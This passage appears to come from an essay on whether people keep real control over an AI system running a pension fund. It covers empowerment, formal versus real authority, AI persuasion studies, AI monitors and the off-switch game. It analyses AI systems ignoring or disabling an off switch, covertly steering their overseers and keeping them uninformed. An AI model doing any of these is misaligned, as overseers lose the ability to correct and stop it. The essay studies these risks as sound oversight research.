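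Sen's idea is also harder to apply to groups. Sen wrote about liberty in matters recognised as a person's own, such as medical treatment. The fund holds one portfolio for a million members, so it can't follow everyone's preference if half want to sell the shares in arms makers and half want to keep them. Pettit, writing in the republican tradition, adds that power is too fragile to count as freedom if it lasts only as long as someone stronger allows it.

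### Measuring control in bits

All three accounts depend on what would have happened if somebody had wanted something else. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control, called empowerment, that puts a number on this. For the fund, let A be the trustees' instruction and S′ the outcome:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

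I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the instruction and the outcome, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The term p(a) is the probability that the trustees give instruction a, and the maximum is over all the ways they could set those probabilities.

Suppose the trustees can choose among eight mandates and each reliably produces a different portfolio. If they choose each mandate equally often, an outsider faces eight equally likely portfolios, which is an uncertainty of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Learning the mandate removes that uncertainty, so the trustees' empowerment is 3 bits. If all eight mandates produce the same portfolio, learning the mandate gives the outsider no information about the portfolio, and empowerment is 0.

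Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the trustees could do, not what they actually do. A board that has kept the same mandate for twenty years still has 3 bits if the other seven mandates would work. People who decide nothing can therefore have as much empowerment as people who change the mandate every week.

Even occasional disobedience reduces empowerment by a surprisingly large amount. With two mandates, cautious and bold, perfect obedience gives the trustees 1 bit of empowerment. If the AI system delivers the wrong portfolio one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If it always delivers the wrong one, empowerment returns to 1 bit, because the trustees could get the cautious portfolio by asking for the bold one, although this would help them only if they knew that the system reversed their requests.

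In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure of human power that comes closer to what people can achieve in practice. They assess how well people could reach a wide range of possible goals, allow for imperfect reasoning, and combine the results in a way that penalizes inequality. They suggest that AI systems could aim to increase this kind of power.

A similar but much simpler calculation shows why knowledge matters. Suppose the trustees are equally likely to want any of eight portfolios. We can compare their empowerment with their average chance of getting the one they want.

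| Arrangement | Empowerment | Chance of getting the portfolio they want |
|---|---|---|
| Each mandate gives a different portfolio, and the trustees know which gives which | 3 bits | 100% |
| Each mandate gives a different portfolio, but the trustees can only guess which | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| Four mandates give one portfolio and four give another, and the trustees know which | 1 bit | 25% |
| All eight mandates give the same portfolio | 0 bits | 12.5% |

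Trustees who can only guess are no more likely to get what they want than trustees whose instructions have no effect. The 12.5% in the bottom row is due to luck alone, and Pettit does not count a preference satisfied by luck as freedom.

Any measure like this depends on judgements that can't be derived mathematically. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different, since eight portfolios that differ by a single share give 3 bits, the same as eight that range from heavy losses to large gains. Somebody also has to choose how far ahead to look, because a mandate might change next month's holdings but make no difference to pensions in thirty years. Weighting goals by importance would help, but people would disagree about the weights. The measure is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how the AI system would respond to mandates that nobody has given it. The trustees could find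 out a little by giving it a different mandate for a small part of the fund and checking whether the holdings change as they should.

### When the AI system shapes the goals

The trustees' empowerment does not depend on why they choose a mandate. Suppose the AI system also writes the board's briefing papers and can reliably lead the trustees to any of the eight mandates by choosing which of eight briefings to give them. The trustees still have 3 bits of empowerment over the portfolio, but the AI system has 3 bits over the trustees. It would obey every instruction they gave, but it would in effect have written those instructions itself.

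The other accounts also have trouble with this case. The trustees set goals, change them and reach them, and the AI system responds to their reasons. They get the portfolio they prefer, and would have got a different one if they had preferred it. Pettit's point about the prisoner covers people who adapt their wishes to what they are going to get anyway. Here, something else determines the trustees' wishes, even though they can have whatever they want.

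Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to an answer. The theory of responsibility behind their tracing condition requires that a person's way of deciding be their own, and it excludes brainwashing, indoctrination, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. But ordinary advice has to be acceptable. If the board reads a correct warning in a briefing that the fund will run short of money in 2040, and raises contributions, it has lost no control. It is hard to tell acceptable influence from the excluded kind, especially when the AI system supplies both the advice and most of the facts.

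AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They also chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

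In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it provides. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasiveness, more so than the number of accurate claims. People mostly could not tell when a persuader was making false claims. This is a problem for a board that relies on long briefings from its AI system. Shorter briefings might help, although an AI system that only matches coached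 champion debaters is still very persuasive.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the AI models they tested outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

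These experiments measured what happens once a persuasive conversation is under way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people covertly during everyday use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

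The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would have shifted a ballot on the policy by about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the secret-argument group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. The arguments also had little effect on those who did receive them. Users in this group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

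That is reassuring about covert political persuasion by general-purpose chatbots, but less so about the fund. The trustees would discuss investments with their AI system all the time, so it would have constant openings to persuade them. It could also argue at length, as the AI systems in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than others. But even the third of users with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, which is very little exposure compared with what a board would get from reading its system's reports every month. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on people who depend on one AI system for most of what they know about their job.

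An AI system can also shape people's goals without trying to, because people ask it to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed over their value judgements or value-laden actions to the assistant. For example, a person deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might come away with false beliefs about the forest. They might know the facts but absorb the assistant's view that jobs matter more than wildlife. Or they might submit a comment it drafted that did not express what they thought.

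Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. These figures mostly measure potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could have detected one only if the user had recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

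The users' behaviour is more worrying for the trustees than the rates. In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to their value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had actually acted against their values. They stayed above average when users had taken on false beliefs, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. So a board's satisfaction with its AI system's advice is poor evidence that the board's goals are still its own.

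Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply to trustees who have worked with the same AI system for ten years, because by then nobody may know what they would have valued without it.

A more practical test is whether the trustees would keep a goal after hearing the best case against it from someone who does not rely on the system. If the board regularly heard from members, an outside economist and a rival AI system, the eight briefings would lead less reliably to the eight mandates, and the AI system would have less than 3 bits of control over the trustees. The rival system might be the least useful of the three, since two AI systems trained on similar material could easily recommend the same goals.

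## Approving decisions that people cannot judge

The pension fund's trustees can know exactly what they want and still be unable to tell whether a particular decision serves it. Suppose the AI system proposes selling a tenth of the fund's shares and lending the money to a foreign port. The trustees have the authority to refuse, but none of them knows anything about ports. They approve because the system's proposals have usually worked out, and they would have approved a loan to a railway for the same reason.

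The trustees here have formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, but the system has real authority, the effective say over which option is chosen. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how different parties can hold these two kinds of authority. They were writing about ordinary organisations, where top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose, and where directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it.

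This can happen without anyone cheating. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. For trustees who know nothing about ports, approving the loan is the best choice, because an alternative picked blindly could be much worse.

### What the right to overrule is worth

In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the fund can make one of several investments, or none. The best one for the fund is worth B. The trustees learn which one it is with probability E, and the system independently learns it with probability e. The system also has a favourite, the option it would choose if left alone. With probability α the favourite is also the trustees' best option, and otherwise it is worth nothing to them. (Aghion and Tirole define α more generally, as the share of B that the principal can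 expect from the agent's favourite, but the arithmetic is the same.) Some of the other investments are so bad that anyone who knows nothing about the options would rather not invest than guess.

A system can favour one option without being selfish, because its goal might be slightly wrong or its training might have left it biased. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents the same numbers with different descriptions. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted what the model already believed.

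The table compares two arrangements. In one, the trustees can overrule the system. In the other, the system has the final word.

| Who learns which option is best | Probability | Benefit if trustees can overrule | Benefit if the system has the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | E·e | B | αB |
| Only the trustees | E·(1−e) | B | B |
| Only the system | (1−E)·e | αB | αB |
| Neither | (1−E)·(1−e) | 0 | 0 |

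When only the trustees know, a system with the final word has nothing of its own to propose, so it takes their suggestion. When only the system knows, trustees with the right to overrule approve its favourite anyway. The right therefore makes a difference only when both know. The trustees then get B instead of αB, a gain of (1−α)B, and this happens with probability E·e. So, holding E and e fixed:

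value of the right to overrule = E·e·(1−α)·B

The system has real authority when it knows and the trustees don't, which has probability (1−E)·e.

Suppose the system nearly always finds out which option is best (e = 0.98), the option it prefers is right for the fund nine times in ten (α = 0.9), and B is 100. If the trustees can judge half of the proposals (E = 0.5), the right to overrule is worth 4.9 per decision, and the system has real authority over 49% of decisions. If they can judge only one in twenty (E = 0.05), their legal powers are the same, but the right is worth 0.49 and the system has real authority over 93% of decisions.

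The right's value as insurance against a system that goes wrong also depends on E. If a faulty update cut α from 0.9 to 0.2, the right would be worth about 39 to trustees who could judge half the proposals, but only about 4 to trustees who could judge one in twenty. The second board would keep approving bad investments, at least until the fund's overall results revealed the problem.

Trustees who can't judge a proposal can also use their veto to block everything until the system rules out the outcome they most fear. In an example from Aghion and Tirole, one of three serious projects would lose the principal money. If the agent can prove which one, the principal can withhold approval until the agent does. The trustees could similarly demand proof that a loan doesn't finance forced labour. This works only when they can check the proof and know what to ask about.

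### Why a better system gets less scrutiny

The calculation holds E fixed, but in practice the trustees decide how hard to study the proposals. In the model, a board that knows the best option gets B and a board that doesn't gets αeB on average, so learning which option is best is worth (1−αe)B to the board. With α at 0.9 and B at 100, this value is 55 if the system finds the best option half the time (e = 0.5) and 11.8 if it does so 98% of the time (e = 0.98). If e and α were both 0.99, the value would be about 2.

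Sensible trustees will therefore study proposals less as the system gets better, even without the "intellectual laziness" that worried Wiener. Studying a proposal takes time, and each improvement in the system reduces the benefit. But they also need to study proposals to find out whether α is as high as they think.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must agree before they can intervene. A part-time board with a fast-moving portfolio would meet all three.

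They also argue that closer supervision can leave a superior worse off, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less incentive to look for good projects. I doubt this matters much for the fund, since there is no obvious reason for an AI system to put in less effort when people check its work. Their result about communication is more worrying. A subordinate gains from helping the superior become informed only if the superior's preferred option gives the subordinate more than a share e of what its own favourite would, and here e is 98%. A system with aims of its own, unlike a fully aligned one, would therefore have a motive to keep the trustees uninformed unless their choices suited it almost perfectly.

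### A few reviewers and millions of decisions

Even trustees who want to check everything may not have the capacity. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), explains why. Suppose a controller faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, and no single response makes two disturbances come out the same. Then:

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

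If the trustees have only ten possible instructions for 1,000 kinds of trouble, there will be at least 100 different outcomes, however cleverly they choose. They would need 1,000 responses to hold the fund to one outcome. Ashby's general point was that a controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only by increasing the variety of its responses.

Suppose the fund's system makes two million decisions a year, counting every trade, vote and staffing choice. Ten full-time reviewers, each judging 20 decisions a day for 220 days, would review 44,000, or 2.2%. Even if they judged each one perfectly, E could not exceed 0.022 across all decisions. In the model, the system would have real authority over about 96% of them, and the right to overrule would be worth about 0.22 per decision.

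Some companies already have more AI output than their staff can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many turned instead to what the paper calls "meta-work", building tools that make the agents' work visible and monitoring the agents' pipelines.

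Under Ashby's law, a small board can control a large system if the board's goal is broad. Trustees who care only whether pensions arrive on time can ignore most differences between portfolios, so they need far fewer responses. They can also set rules that reduce the variety before it reaches them. For example, one rule against buying shares in arms makers settles thousands of trades at once. Such rules reduce flexibility, as any narrow mandate does.

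Sampling also helps, but mainly to catch common mistakes. If one decision in a thousand is bad, the ten reviewers should see about 44 bad ones in a year. If only ten of the two million decisions are bad, the reviewers have about a 20% chance of seeing even one. For a pension fund, rare mistakes may matter most, because a single huge bad loan can do more damage than thousands of poor trades.

Software developers have found a similar way to save attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. Each limit or plan covers many actions, so it takes less attention per action. This may explain why users of Anthropic's coding agent approved almost every individual permission request but rejected more than a third of plans. Knowing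 the subject also seems to matter more than knowing how to code. Anthropic found that people working in their own field of expertise succeeded more often with the agent and recovered more easily from misunderstandings.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of who has real authority. People might approve nearly every request because nearly every request is good, or because they have stopped reading. When experienced users approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt more often, they may be sensibly shifting from checking each step to watching for trouble. To find out whether people still catch bad requests, someone would have to slip some in and measure how often people approve them.

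### What experts do with an AI system's advice

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic experiment on expert judgement by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, came close to that test. The researchers recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each analysed data about a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised the farms' productivity and then recommend expanding or closing it.

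In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options: how to measure productivity, how to compare the farms, which farms to include, and whether to give larger producers more weight. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants didn't know about the coin flip.

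Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

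Both options were defensible, so these people were not simply falling for bad advice. The agent may also have saved them from worse mistakes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that using the agent cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who thinks two options are about equally good may reasonably accept the suggestion of an agent this helpful.

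Yet in an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). So participants were most independent on the decision that looked most important, but much of that decision already depended on earlier choices they had let the agent make.

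The study was small and took place in a single session on an invented problem. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But the effect on the analytical decisions is far too large to be chance, and the participants were experts working in their own field. Most trustees would know less about investment than the participants knew about statistics.

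Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that there is a best option to discover. When two options are both defensible, further study may not settle which is better, and the choice depends on assumptions or values. A pension fund faces many choices like this, such as how much weight to give the next decade relative to the one after. If the trustees always follow the system's recommendation, the system in effect sets part of the fund's goal.

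People may also lose their say when an AI system chooses which options they see, like the ruler whose advisers chose what reached him. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader therefore suggests that companies record what a system ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result.

Greater expertise can make people less willing to defer to an AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left some of the test unfinished so they could break the task down and scrutinise the agent's work, which would have lowered their scores if an employer had counted only finished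 tasks.

### Losing the skill to judge

Trustees who can judge the system at first may lose that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

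A drop of six percentage points in such a short time is striking, but the study was observational. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Whatever the cause, a patient is harmed in the same way if the doctor misses a growth when the AI is unavailable.

People who hand their work to AI while they are still learning may never become able to judge its decisions. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. A young analyst at the fund who asks the system why it prefers a bond may therefore learn more than one who only forwards its recommendations.

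Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. It starts from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Constant permission requests from AI agents add approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, which makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring.

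They still favour human oversight. They want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. At the fund, trustees could write down their own view before seeing the system's, which would guard against anchoring, the tendency to agree with whatever answer one sees first. A few staff could manage a small portfolio without the system. These measures cost money, and the fund would appear to get nothing back in years when the system worked well. Mitchell and colleagues observe that existing rules specify what overseers must be able to do, but include little about whether they realistically can.

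### AI systems reviewing AI systems

An AI reviewer could read all two million of the fund's decisions. It is already typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

That solves the problem of volume, but whether it restores the trustees' say depends on what the reviewer tells them. If the reviewer explains, in terms they can check, why a loan breaks their mandate, they learn something and E goes up. If they block whatever it flags and approve the rest, they have given real authority over those decisions to a second system, which they may understand no better than the first.

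The trustees would still have gained something, because judging one reviewer is easier than judging two million decisions. They could plant 100 trades they know are bad and count how many the reviewer catches. But a reviewer that scores well may still miss kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Suppose it catches 90% of ordinary bad trades but none that come from blind spots it shares with the investing system. If half of the real bad trades come from those blind spots, the reviewer will catch only 45 out of 100.

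Two similar AI systems are likely to share blind spots. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed inexpensive experiments to follow up on recent research papers. A team of agents built on one model did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using that model. IT之家's report on the study of the 50 analysts includes a warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. For example, two pension funds might each be reassured that the other had reached the same conclusion, when both conclusions came from the same model.

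AI reviewers can still be about as good as experts at some kinds of judgement. For *InsightPro* (2026), three human experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system produced each one. Averaged over six qualities, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The exception was soundness, on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Soundness was also the quality on which the experts agreed least. This is a problem for the trustees, who most need a reviewer to judge whether a proposal is sound. Agreement with experts also shows only that a reviewer would be a fair substitute for another expert, not that it is right.

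A reviewer also needs evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models before their release. They call a system monitorable to the extent that it can be caught doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. A stronger reviewer may make up for some of this. But if the investing system's reasoning no longer shows why it chose the port, the reviewer will have to judge the loan mostly on its merits, much as a very knowledgeable trustee would.

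AI companies seem to have kept some of the larger decisions for people. *rTaste* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. These companies know more than anyone about using AI to review AI, and the fund would delegate more than they appear to.

### When overruling does harm

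The right to overrule can do harm, because people sometimes think they know better when they don't. It has looked weak but harmless so far because the trustees in the model use it only when they know the best option. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika discuss an experiment in which an AI tool performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they often overrode the tool even when its predictions were confident.

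The gap between people and AI systems can be much larger than that. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If both faced the same 100 hard cases, the system would be right and the physician wrong in at least 47, while the reverse could happen in at most 17. A hospital that let physicians override the system's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it would do its patients a great deal of harm.

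However, the physicians in that study made their own diagnoses, and checking a diagnosis is often easier than making one. A doctor who could never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the patient's blood test rules it out. The cases also had known answers, so it was possible to establish that the system was better, but nobody can know the result of a thirty-year investment in the week it is made.

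False confidence can be added to the model. Suppose that with probability m the trustees wrongly believe they know best, overrule the system, and end up with an investment worth nothing. Had they left the system alone, they would have got eαB on average, so false confidence costs them m·e·α·B. The right to overrule does more good than harm only if E·e·(1−α)·B is larger than that, which simplifies to:

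m < E·(1−α)/α

With α at 0.9, m has to be less than a ninth of E. Trustees who can judge half the proposals therefore have to be wrongly confident about fewer than one decision in 18, and those who can judge one proposal in 20 about fewer than one decision in 180. Overruling often is thus riskiest for boards that know little, and boards sometimes overestimate what they know.

The system's superior accuracy is a strong argument against overruling individual decisions on a hunch, but a weaker one against keeping the right to overrule them. The trustees could keep their veto for cases where they have checkable evidence of a problem, such as a breach of the mandate, and let other decisions stand. They could also use their own judgement on questions with no correct answer, such as whether to hold shares in arms makers, because the system's accuracy gives it no special authority there.

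Another fear is that the more an AI system knows relative to its principals, the more it will take for itself. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the economic literature on principals and agents and found no general rule that better-informed agents take more. They also cautioned that this literature can't offer much reassurance, because it has few models of principals who are much less capable than their agents.

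Aghion and Tirole's model shows how an agent's knowledge can help both sides. If E stays at 0.05 and α at 0.9, and the system improves from finding the best option half the time to finding it 98% of the time, its real authority rises from about 48% of decisions to 93%. The fund's average loss from approving favourites that aren't the best option roughly doubles, from 4.8 to 9.3 per decision, but its average benefit also rises, from 48 to 89. Trustees who care only about paying pensions should welcome the improvement, as long as α stays the same. If α fell, they might well not notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advisers had secret instructions to steer people towards worse options, and most people still rated them helpful.

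## Taking a delegated decision back

If a board does harm when it overrules its AI system, it can let the system's individual decisions stand and still keep the power to end the arrangement. Many people think that power is enough for control. Voters could not write a national budget, but they can remove the government that wrote it, and few people would say voters lose control of the country between elections.

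### Final control

The political theorist Robert Dahl built this idea into his account of democracy. In *On Democracy* (1998), he imagines an association whose members want to govern themselves as equals. He argues that equal votes are not enough, because a few large property owners could accept them and then propose that an executive committee, open only to themselves, choose which matters the members vote on. The committee would never lose, because it would never let a threatening proposal reach a vote. The members must therefore control the agenda. By this Dahl means that they alone decide how matters come up for decision and can always change the association's policies. He had called this "final control of the agenda by the citizens" in *and a Response* (1979), a reply to his critic Philip Green.

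People can delegate many decisions and still keep final control. Flanagan (2024), in *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, attributes to Dahl's earlier work the view that citizens may leave a matter to judges, administrators or legislators if they keep the right to take it back. He also quotes Dahl's warning that "what begins as delegation might end as alienation", where alienating authority means giving it up permanently. Rousseau drew a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. In a passage reprinted in *Delegating Legislative Power*, he called government a mere commission, whose power the sovereign people can "limit, modify or recover at pleasure".

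Flanagan sees a stronger requirement in Dahl's later work, that citizens can take back the decision on any single issue whenever they like. At the pension fund, trustees who object only to the AI system's shares in arms makers would like to take back that one decision. If they can only dismiss the whole system, they will probably put up with the shares.

On the weaker view, an agent can defy its principal and still be under control. Flanagan's example is Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament for Bristol, who voted for freer Irish trade with Britain against his electors' wishes. On this view they still controlled him because they could replace him, even though they couldn't make him vote as they wanted.

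Flanagan thinks the weaker view is too permissive. A people who regularly elected one person, or an AI system, to make all their laws would keep the final say over how they are governed, but they would be a strange model of democracy. Someone who believes that revocable delegation preserves control can accept this, because control is not the same as democracy. People could control an autocrat, but only if they can actually remove that autocrat.

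To take the decision back, the fund's trustees would need at least four things. They need a legal right to dismiss the system, which a twenty-year contract with no break clause would deny them. The system has to comply with the dismissal. Some person or other system must be able to take over the work, and the fund must be able to pay for the change. The legal right is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the contract, but the trustees can still have that right when the other conditions no longer hold.

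### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out when a rational system would still let people switch it off.

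Their game has one human and one robot. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, and she can't write it down correctly. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the fund's system is considering an action that is worth +10 to the members with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

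acting at once = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

deferring to a perfect judge = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

A perfect judge stops the action only when it would do harm, so a system that cares only about the members gains by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could either help or harm, even if it is already fairly confident which. The result depends on the system treating the human's choice as evidence about what is good for her. If it treated her use of the switch as random, it would have no positive reason to wait.

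Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly at rate ε, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, then:

deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε

Deferring is better than acting at once only if ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the system always went ahead, it would be wrong 30% of the time. It should still defer to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, because her vetoes sometimes prevent a loss of 20.

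The tolerance for human error shrinks as the system improves. If the system can find actions that are good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Few boards could judge loans to foreign ports that well. Above that error rate, a system devoted entirely to people's interests would ignore the switch, and on average they would be better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

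The system does this calculation with its own beliefs, so if a flaw in its training has left it confident about the wrong goal, it will still get 9.7 for acting and still ignore the trustees when they most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. But they don't recommend making systems as unsure as possible, because a system with too little confidence gets less done for the people it serves. They found that this loss grows as the system has more actions to choose from.

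They also treat human error more favourably than a fixed ε does, by assuming that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That may be true of someone choosing lunch, but a pension board could easily make the most mistakes on its biggest decisions, which are often the least familiar. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops such assumptions and shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, the system's choice depends on just five statistics. Neither version covers a system that can learn from other sources what people want. Such a system might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

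### Training a system to accept correction

Developers can also train a model to accept correction whatever the calculation recommends. Anthropic tries to do this through its constitution, a document describing the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give not undermining human oversight priority even over its wider ethical judgement, at least during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree, or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not resist correction or shutdown through deception, sabotage or escape. Burke's position was similar, since he refused his electors' instructions but did not stop them from replacing him. Anthropic does not want this priority to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement, because faulty training could leave a model with bad values and full confidence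 in them.

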